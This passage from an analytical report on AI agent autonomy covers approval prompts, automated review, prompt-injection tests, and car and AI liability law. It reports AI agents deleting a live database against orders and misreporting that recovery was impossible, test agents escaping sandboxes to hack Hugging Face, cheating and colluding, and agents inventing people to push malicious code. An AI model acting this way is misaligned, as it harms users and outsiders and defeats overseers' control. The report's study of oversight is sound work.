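| Stage | Who reviews actions by default | Anthropic's advice about auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Optional preview | User | Use it in isolated environments |
| From August 14, 2026 | Second AI model, for individuals and small teams | Check high-stakes changes to live systems yourself |
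| By November 2026 | Second AI model, on every plan | Don't let it replace review of sensitive operations |

The main remaining exception is for organisations that use a special configuration for American health-privacy law. Their sessions still start with manual approval.

Anthropic advertised the change partly as a way to get more done. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The 25% may overstate the benefit, because productive programmers may have been more likely to adopt auto mode, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work.

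The company also argued that auto mode was safer, citing an experiment in which the second model caught far more dangerous commands than people did. If that result holds in ordinary use, the change both increased autonomy and reduced harm. OpenAI makes a similar case for Auto-review, an optional mode in which a separate agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review stops to ask a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does. They argue that constant prompts drive users to turn off the protections altogether. The interruptions also reduce productivity, they write, and a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes".

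In both cases the commercial motive and the safety argument favour the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more. A company adopting a safety check that customers disliked would be better evidence. Anthropic did accept one cost when it stopped charging most subscribers for the extra tokens that the second model uses. That makes the check cheaper for customers, but it also gives them one less reason to avoid auto mode.

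According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This is harder to justify as a safety measure, because the February study described the agent's own pauses as an important kind of oversight. It found that Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The second model can block a dangerous command, but it may not detect that the agent has misunderstood what the user wanted.

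Users remain responsible for the outcome. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," an engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck, explaining why he still checks changes to live systems by hand. Tesla tells its drivers much the same. But Tesla's system depends on a driver who may not be paying attention, whereas Anthropic doesn't claim that a person has reviewed each action in auto mode. If auto mode lets through something disastrous, Anthropic can't say that the user clicked "approve", so its share of the harm, f, might even rise.

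### One commercial failure and two failed tests

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no changes without his approval, but it still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did, as Fortune reported.

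The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working on a development version should never have been able to delete live data. The company began separating development and live databases automatically, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent could only plan. Lemkin's ban on changes had been an instruction that the agent could disregard. Separating the databases limited what the agent could reach, and the planning mode would give customers a less autonomous option.

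The other two incidents happened in tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of several models, mainly one it had no plans to release. The agents escaped their intended isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, but didn't affect OpenAI's customers. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission.

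OpenAI identified several causes. It had run the test with weaker safeguards than its products have. Training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and the agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test. They also rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An internal team had seen unauthorised communication in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant it was, and testing resumed.

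Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

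AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests. The task was hard, and a mistake in some of the instructions made it look impossible without breaking the rules. Nobody was monitoring the runs with tools designed to stop such behaviour as it happened. But AISI says these conditions don't fully explain the result, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

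Only the Replit incident involved a product that a customer was using, and it isn't known whether the company had put off separating the databases to launch sooner. The two tests are evidence about how much harm an agent might do with few checks, but not that companies sell agents in that state. They resemble Uber's crash in Tempe more than a crash in a customer's Tesla, because an organisation testing its technology exposed outsiders to the risk.

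Milder problems do occur in everyday work. Anthropic describes three that auto mode stopped while its own staff were using Claude. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training runs.

### How far the comparison with cars holds

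Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is the best reason to allow agents more autonomy than cars. But the chance of an irreversible action grows with the length of the task. If such actions were spread evenly, a chain of ten actions would have an 8% chance of including at least one, and a chain of 100 would have a 55% chance. Most of these irreversible actions would be harmless, like an ordinary email. Even when a mistake is reversible, someone has to notice it and know it can be undone. Lemkin might have lost his data if he had believed what the agent told him.

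Replit's separation of databases and OpenAI's sandbox limit what agents can reach, much as an operating domain limits where a self-driving car can drive. Such limits are often easier to enforce in software than on roads, and customers may hardly notice them. But OpenAI's agents looked for a way around their limits to finish a task, which a car doesn't do, so a limit that would contain an ordinary program may not contain a capable agent.

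The person who chooses an agent's settings usually has more to lose from its mistakes than bystanders do. This should make customers more careful than they would be with a car, which can kill bystanders. But the records in Lemkin's database were about other people, and an agent with access to email or the internet can harm people who have no connection to its user.

AI agents read web pages and messages that an attacker may have written to manipulate them, a technique called prompt injection. Other drivers make mistakes around self-driving cars, but they rarely try to trick one into crashing. Anthropic hired the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, trying each ten times.

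| Agent and setting | Successful attacks out of 720 |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0 for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 137 |

For OpenAI's model, automated review prevented more than two-thirds of the successful attacks. The comparison between companies is less reliable because Anthropic commissioned it, the test left out the protections in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Zero successes also doesn't mean there is no risk, since 72 scenarios can't cover everything attackers will think of. An agent's safety record can become worthless once somebody discovers a new kind of attack, whereas a car's crash rate on familiar roads is a fair guide to next month's rate.

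Copies of the same agent can all make the same mistake, just as several Teslas with the same software did at one junction in Maryland. But one car's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face break-in passed their discoveries to each other. On a smaller scale, AISI saw later agents reuse accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Large losses from agents could therefore arrive all at once, and years of small losses would give little warning of them. Shared software also makes it easier to reduce autonomy quickly. Anthropic can turn off auto mode remotely, so that affected sessions start with manual approval. This would reduce autonomy much faster than the Autopilot recall could have.

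Researchers struggle to calculate how often cars crash while using partial automation because carmakers don't publish the miles driven with it. The data on agents are worse, since even the count of incidents is unreliable. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written entry in an international database, describes the data loss caused by Replit's agent as permanent, although Lemkin got his data back.

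The closest thing to a crash rate comes from Anthropic, which used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. How the modes compare across all sessions depends on how often each was flagged. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, such harm would be slightly more common in auto mode. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions for each mode.

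Agents also have no equivalent of the NTSB. The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic argued in February that people usually give models less autonomy than they could handle, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, yet only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times staff stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

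If Anthropic is right, some of the move towards autonomy corrects settings that were too cautious. A programmer who approves a hundred harmless commands loses time without making anyone safer.

The comparison with METR's estimate is weak, though, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. The five-hour figure is how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs, and METR's tests have no real-world consequences. A model that fails half the time on such tasks may also be unsuited to unsupervised work, depending on what happens when it fails. The figures from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence, but a model can succeed at a task and still cause harm, and the model was improving over those months. Anthropic also earns more when customers give its agents more to do.

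The overhang is most believable for work that people can check before using it. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he had left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. It produced three proposed code changes, which he could inspect in the morning. An agent that spent those seven hours changing a live database would have just as much autonomy, but any damage might have reached customers by morning.

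## Does asking a person to approve each action keep an agent safe?

Anthropic defended removing most approval prompts partly by arguing that they had protected very few people. Its evidence that people approve dangerous actions when prompted is fairly strong, and independent studies support it. But instead of removing ineffective prompts, a company could ask fewer and clearer questions, or limit what the agent can access.

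### Actions, plans and access

Suppose the clerk from the invoice example asks an agent to pay the month's suppliers. The firm can control the agent in several ways, and the clerk has to do different things under each.

| Method | What the person decides | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Whether this command or payment may go ahead | Attention many times per task, and an understanding of what each action does |
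| Approving a plan | Whether the agent's proposed approach is right | Time to read it, and an idea of how the job should go |
| Limiting access | Which files, websites and accounts the agent can reach | Knowing in advance what the task will require |

Approval prompts are often hard to judge because they show a command and not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The same study examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. Programmers can at least read most commands, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* accepts that office workers shouldn't be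 expected to.

A plan is shorter and usually in ordinary language. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of agents doing everyday tasks such as currency transactions, people edited the agent's plan before overseeing the individual steps. But a plan can't list everything an agent will do when something goes wrong. For example, Claude tried to publish an internal Anthropic report on a public site only after an upload had failed, so a plan wouldn't have included the attempt.

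With access limits, the agent works freely inside a boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that the boundary has to cover both files and the network, because an agent that can reach any website could send private files to an attacker. Limits can also be specific, such as letting an agent change files but not delete them. The clerk's firm could give the agent a bank account holding only the month's supplier budget, which would cap the loss even if nobody was watching. Choosing the boundary beforehand is difficult, because the agent keeps stopping if the boundary is too tight, and a loose one protects very little.

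Companies often combine approval requests with access limits. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Of these, 15 asked for approval while running and 16 let users set access limits, so at least 10 did both.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review individual actions. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

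Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The results overlapped as follows:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester's review to auto mode would therefore have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would still have got past both.

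The testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with research on vigilance. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so were more likely to reach 50.

Anthropic sells auto mode, the product that did better, so it had a commercial reason to prefer it, and it tested its own reviewer in an experiment it had set up. It also reported the share of dangerous commands the reviewer caught but not the share of harmless ones it blocked. Both figures matter because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones and be useless. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions included a block, so auto mode evidently doesn't block everything, but some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

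The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs. They had no database to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The figure for ordinary users could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. But to match auto mode, ordinary users would need to catch 6.5 times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among flagged sessions, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where deleting rows from a live database scores 7. Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and these came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Auto mode was still optional then, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work from those who approved actions manually.

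### What independent studies found

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted on his blog that constant approval prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. He worried most about malicious software packages, because the command to run one can look ordinary. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

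Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have repeated the experiment, but Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to say this (61%) as the rest (67%), and chance could easily explain the difference.

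Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The exact percentages aren't very reliable because the survey asked volunteers to describe their own behaviour, but people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

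*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did better. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the seven. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 13.6%, because Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions, saw only 18 prompts and had nothing else to do. Some of the seven were also fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

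A second group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. These people blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Participants in every group reported feeling in control, so customer satisfaction would be a poor guide to whether a permission system works.

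### Why do people reject plans more often?

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, people refuse 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of plans. These rates don't show how carefully people review actions or plans. Most commands are harmless, and if 97% of them are fine, approving 97% is about right. A person may also reject a safe plan because they want a different design. To learn whether plan approval catches danger, someone would have to insert dangerous steps into plans and count how many people noticed, as Anthropic did with commands.

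The gap probably reflects a difference in what people care about and can judge, since they mostly choose the goal and leave the details to Claude. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A prompt to approve one command doesn't address either of the first two problems.

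Plan approval therefore looks like a good way to catch misunderstandings early, but there is no good evidence yet that it prevents the damage a single bad command can do.

### What should replace a prompt nobody reads?

Anthropic's experiment compared auto mode only with people who were mostly not paying attention, and didn't test a group who were in a position to review well. This limits the case for more autonomy, which is that if prompts stop almost nothing, removing them saves time with little loss of safety. As with the invoices, removing prompts looks safe only when compared with keeping a reviewer who ignores them.

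One way to create such a group would be to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If it asks about all 1,000 and the person catches 10% of the dangerous ones, the person stops one. Now suppose it asks only about the 50 that look riskiest, which include eight of the dangerous ones. If the person is more attentive with fewer requests and catches half of the eight, they stop four. But if their attention doesn't improve and they still catch 10%, they stop 0.8 on average, slightly fewer than when the agent asked about every action.

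It is unclear whether people pay more attention when they are asked less often. In Yan's third group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. These people blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than those who had to approve all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this is only weak evidence against asking less often. The wording of the questions may matter as well as their number. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still suggests manual approval for sensitive work, which makes sense if people review a few important commands better than a hundred trivial ones.

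Wang and colleagues make the best case for keeping people involved. They argue that only the user knows what they meant by a vague instruction such as "fix this bug", and that an attacker who can fool the agent may also fool the model that reviews it. They compare approval prompts to early browser security warnings, which most people ignored until researchers made them rarer and clearer. They also argue that the industry agrees, because none of the 21 products relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has changed its default, but the point about vague instructions doesn't depend on what companies do.

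Access limits work even when neither the person nor the model notices anything wrong. In a February 2026 exercise that Anthropic describes, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending login details to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee supplied the instructions, Claude had no obvious reason to distrust them, and the employee might well have approved each step. Blocking Claude's access to the login file or the outside address would have stopped the theft.

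Limits can also reduce the number of approval prompts. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox, prompts fell by 84%. So a user may get a more autonomous agent and less risk at the same time. But limits tend to loosen, because the boundary widens each time a user clicks "always allow", and Wang and colleagues found only two products with any way to narrow it again. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue. A product that treats it as a lasting preference could permanently allow an action that the user approved without paying attention.

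A better experiment would have people do work they care about and randomly assign them to one of four safeguards: frequent prompts, a few plain-language prompts, a tight sandbox or automated review. It would measure the harm done, the useful work finished and the harmless actions blocked. Anthropic's results are a good reason to distrust frequent prompts, but until someone runs this experiment, we can't be confident which alternative is best.

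### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, which the Act calls automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The oversight required depends on the system's risk, autonomy and setting, and the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action.

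None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 delayed them, the National Law Review reports. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into other products, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing federation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's high-risk chapter, which include Article 14.

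Even then, the duty probably won't cover a typical agent. For stand-alone systems, it depends mainly on whether the intended use is on a list that includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The duty normally wouldn't cover an agent that writes code or pays invoices, but it would normally cover one sold to rank job applicants. A company that adapts a general agent to rank applicants could take on the provider's duties itself.

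A provider might try to meet the duty with a prompt that users approve 97% of the time. A regulator could object on the grounds that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". To check, the regulator could repeat Anthropic's experiment on the product, using harmless imitations of dangerous actions, and count how many of them users stop.

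## Can liability and insurance make sellers bear the cost of harm?

If approval prompts don't stop much harm, another way to limit autonomy is to make sellers pay for more of the harm their products cause. In 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a crash involving Autopilot, but Tesla has appealed. The law on AI agents is newer, and insurers are still deciding whether to cover harm caused by agents.

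### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Claims against carmakers often rely on a third rule, product defect, which requires the victim to prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. When the alleged defect is in the design, that often means showing that a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

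Suppose a supervised driving system causes $500 of harm per car each year, and a better driver monitor would prevent $200 of it.

| Rule | Seller pays without the monitor | Seller pays with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $200 | $0 |
| Defective design | $200 | $0 |
| Strict liability | $500 | $300 |

A $100 monitor is worth fitting under all three rules. But once the seller has fitted it, the first two rules add nothing to the seller's share of harm, f, so the seller has no legal reason to consider making the car less autonomous unless a court treats the autonomy itself as the defect.

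Many courts also reduce what a company owes if the driver was partly to blame. If a jury assigns two-thirds of the blame to the driver, the $200 falls to about $67, and the $100 monitor no longer pays for itself.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited its own speed to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

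The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that help both sides. McGee admitted he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew stopping at signs was his job. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

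However, the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. McGee testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car. According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the company let it run on Card Sound Road. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and kept using Autopilot.

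The victims' side argued that the design was defective because Tesla had not:

- blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- used a camera to check that the driver was watching
- made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane.

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Judge Beth Bloom let both claims go to trial but dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She thought drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

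Tesla blamed McGee alone. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that any safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers" while protecting many others. Tesla's position has some force because Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the company made the product, and the victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have been looking for his phone even without Autopilot.

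The 23 lockouts are harder for Tesla to explain. The company had recorded them, and it could have made them longer with only a software change. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, testified that the suspension Tesla added in its 2023 recall would "probably" have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day. Her testimony doesn't prove he would have driven safely, but it suggests that Tesla had a cheap alternative.

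### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. It found McGee, who was not a defendant in the trial, 67% at fault and Tesla 33%, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit in March, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

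In its motion, Tesla mainly asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, but it also proposed several ways to reduce the award.

| Outcome | Tesla pays | Share of the $129 million |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $243 million | 188% |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's compensatory share | $170 million | 132% |
| Punitive damages capped at Tesla's compensatory share | $85 million | 66% |
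| No punitive damages | $43 million | 33% |
| Tesla wins outright | Nothing | 0% |

The percentages show what f would be, from legal claims alone, if every such crash led to the same result, but most don't. If Tesla paid at the full rate for a tenth of the harm and nothing for the rest, legal claims would contribute about 0.19 to f, or 0.03 without punitive damages. This is the best economic argument for punitive damages, because a company that usually escapes payment must pay more than the victims' losses when it is caught if it is to bear the full cost of the harm it causes.

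Tesla argues that Florida law bars any punitive damages in this case. It relies on a 2025 ruling by a state appeals court in a lawsuit over the Delray Beach crash, in which another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck.

Tesla's supporters also say the verdict will discourage new safety features. Business groups warn in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false alarms and collisions from behind. That is a reasonable objection to one of the three missing features, but a weak one to blocking Autopilot on roads Tesla said it wasn't intended for. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

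The $243 million award is small for a company of Tesla's size. Tesla (2026) reported revenue of $22.39 billion for the first quarter of 2026, so the award equals about one day's sales, though it is also half of that quarter's profit. Tesla told investors that it had set aside only an "immaterial" amount for the case. A single verdict of this size wouldn't make Tesla change its products, but dozens might.

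### Settlements after the verdict

Tesla has since settled several other cases before a jury decided them. In September 2025 it reached confidential settlements over two fatal crashes in California, according to Reuters' *Tesla settles two 2019 California autopilot crash lawsuits* (2025).

In mid-2026 Tesla settled with the daughter of Johna Story, the pedestrian whose death led to NHTSA's inquiry into FSD and poor visibility. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) says the terms are secret. In September Tesla settled another lawsuit, over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the judge had found the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and had allowed claims about Elon Musk's statements to proceed.

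The verdict probably made Tesla more willing to settle or raised the price of settling, but Tesla had settled cases before. It settled the Delray Beach case days before the Benavides trial began, as Sri reports in *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit*. It had also won an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that Benavides was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party. Jurors may find it harder to excuse a company when the person who died never chose to use its product.

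Because the settlements are confidential, nobody outside Tesla can calculate how much of the harm it now pays for. The settlements also keep evidence out of public trials, where customers and regulators might learn from it. More cases are coming. In June 2026, the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and a driver after a Model 3 crashed into her home in Katy, Texas (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

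### When the maker takes responsibility

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system that lets the driver stop watching the road. The company said publicly that it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while it was driving. A driver who ignored a request to take over could still be liable.

In the United States, Mercedes limited the system to certain freeways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather, at up to 40 mph and behind another car. This is how a seller with a high f should behave, although European rules and the technology also imposed limits. German regulators later approved a version that could go up to 95 km/h (59 mph).

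Few people seem to have wanted Drive Pilot. Mercedes charged American customers $2,500 a year, about twice the price of Tesla's FSD subscription, for a system that worked mainly in traffic jams. Fortune reported in April 2024 that one of the 65 equipped cars offered for sale in California had sold. In January 2026, Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. The company shifted its focus to a more versatile Level 2 system, which makes the driver responsible again.

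Drive Pilot was expensive and rarely usable, so its failure doesn't show that customers place no value on a maker's promise to pay. But it does show a problem with making companies liable only when they tell drivers they can stop watching. A company can avoid the cost of liability by selling supervised driving instead, as in the worked example of the three car settings.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require a company to take responsibility for how a car drives when the government authorises it as self-driving. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. If the car signals the person to take over and they don't respond in time, they lose this protection. The government can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation.

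Victims' compensation works differently. Under an earlier law from 2018, the car's insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so victims don't have to wait for a dispute over whether the software was defective. But the manufacturer bears the cost only if insurers win those claims or charge more to insure its cars. The transfer also doesn't apply to supervised systems, so Britain has the same gap that Mercedes's customers exposed.

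### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

Lawmakers and prosecutors have started to apply similar ideas to AI agents.

| Law or case | What a seller would pay for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Nothing new, but it removes one defence | Victims still have to prove their case |
| EU product liability directive, from December 9, 2026 | Injury, and damage to private property or data, from defective software | Most business and purely financial losses |
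| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Harm to outsiders from poor safeguards during testing, if the state wins | Harm from agents that customers run |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Unintended actions by a model against third parties | The user's own losses |

California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Replit, for example, couldn't defend itself against a claim there by arguing that its agent deleted a customer's database on its own initiative. But the company could still argue that it took reasonable care, or that the customer was partly to blame for giving the agent access. The law therefore keeps f from falling as autonomy increases, but does little to raise f.

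The EU directive goes further because it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely. The company can also be liable for defects introduced by its later updates, which matters for agents whose default settings change within months.

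However, only individuals can claim, and the directive leaves out data used for work. Someone whose agent deleted their family photos could have a case, but a firm whose agent paid a fraudulent invoice would not, and the owner of a deleted business database probably wouldn't either. The directive excludes most of the damage that today's agents do, so it may initially matter more for cars. It also covers only products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

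California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. About six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team had noticed agents communicating without permission, which should help the state argue that the company could have foreseen trouble. But the agents were hacking as part of a test, so a ruling might not apply to a coding agent that does something unexpected while working for a customer.

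Attorneys general from several other states wrote to OpenAI on August 4, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Alabama later issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The month before, Alabama had asked a court to throw out the verdict against Tesla. The cases involve different laws, but state officials evidently don't favour strict treatment of every company that sells autonomous products.

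The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That would cover victims like Hugging Face, which had no contract with the developer and whose losses the developer could otherwise ignore. Users would still bear their own losses, which is reasonable if they understand the risk. Buyers in the car example didn't, so making the seller pay for all third-party harm was barely enough to get it to switch from unsupervised to supervised driving.

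### How insurers treat agents

Insurance can turn the uncertain cost of a lawsuit into a yearly premium. If an insurer charges less for a safer product, the company saves money by making it safer, even if nobody ever sues. But if every company pays the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive, because the insurer pays for the harm.

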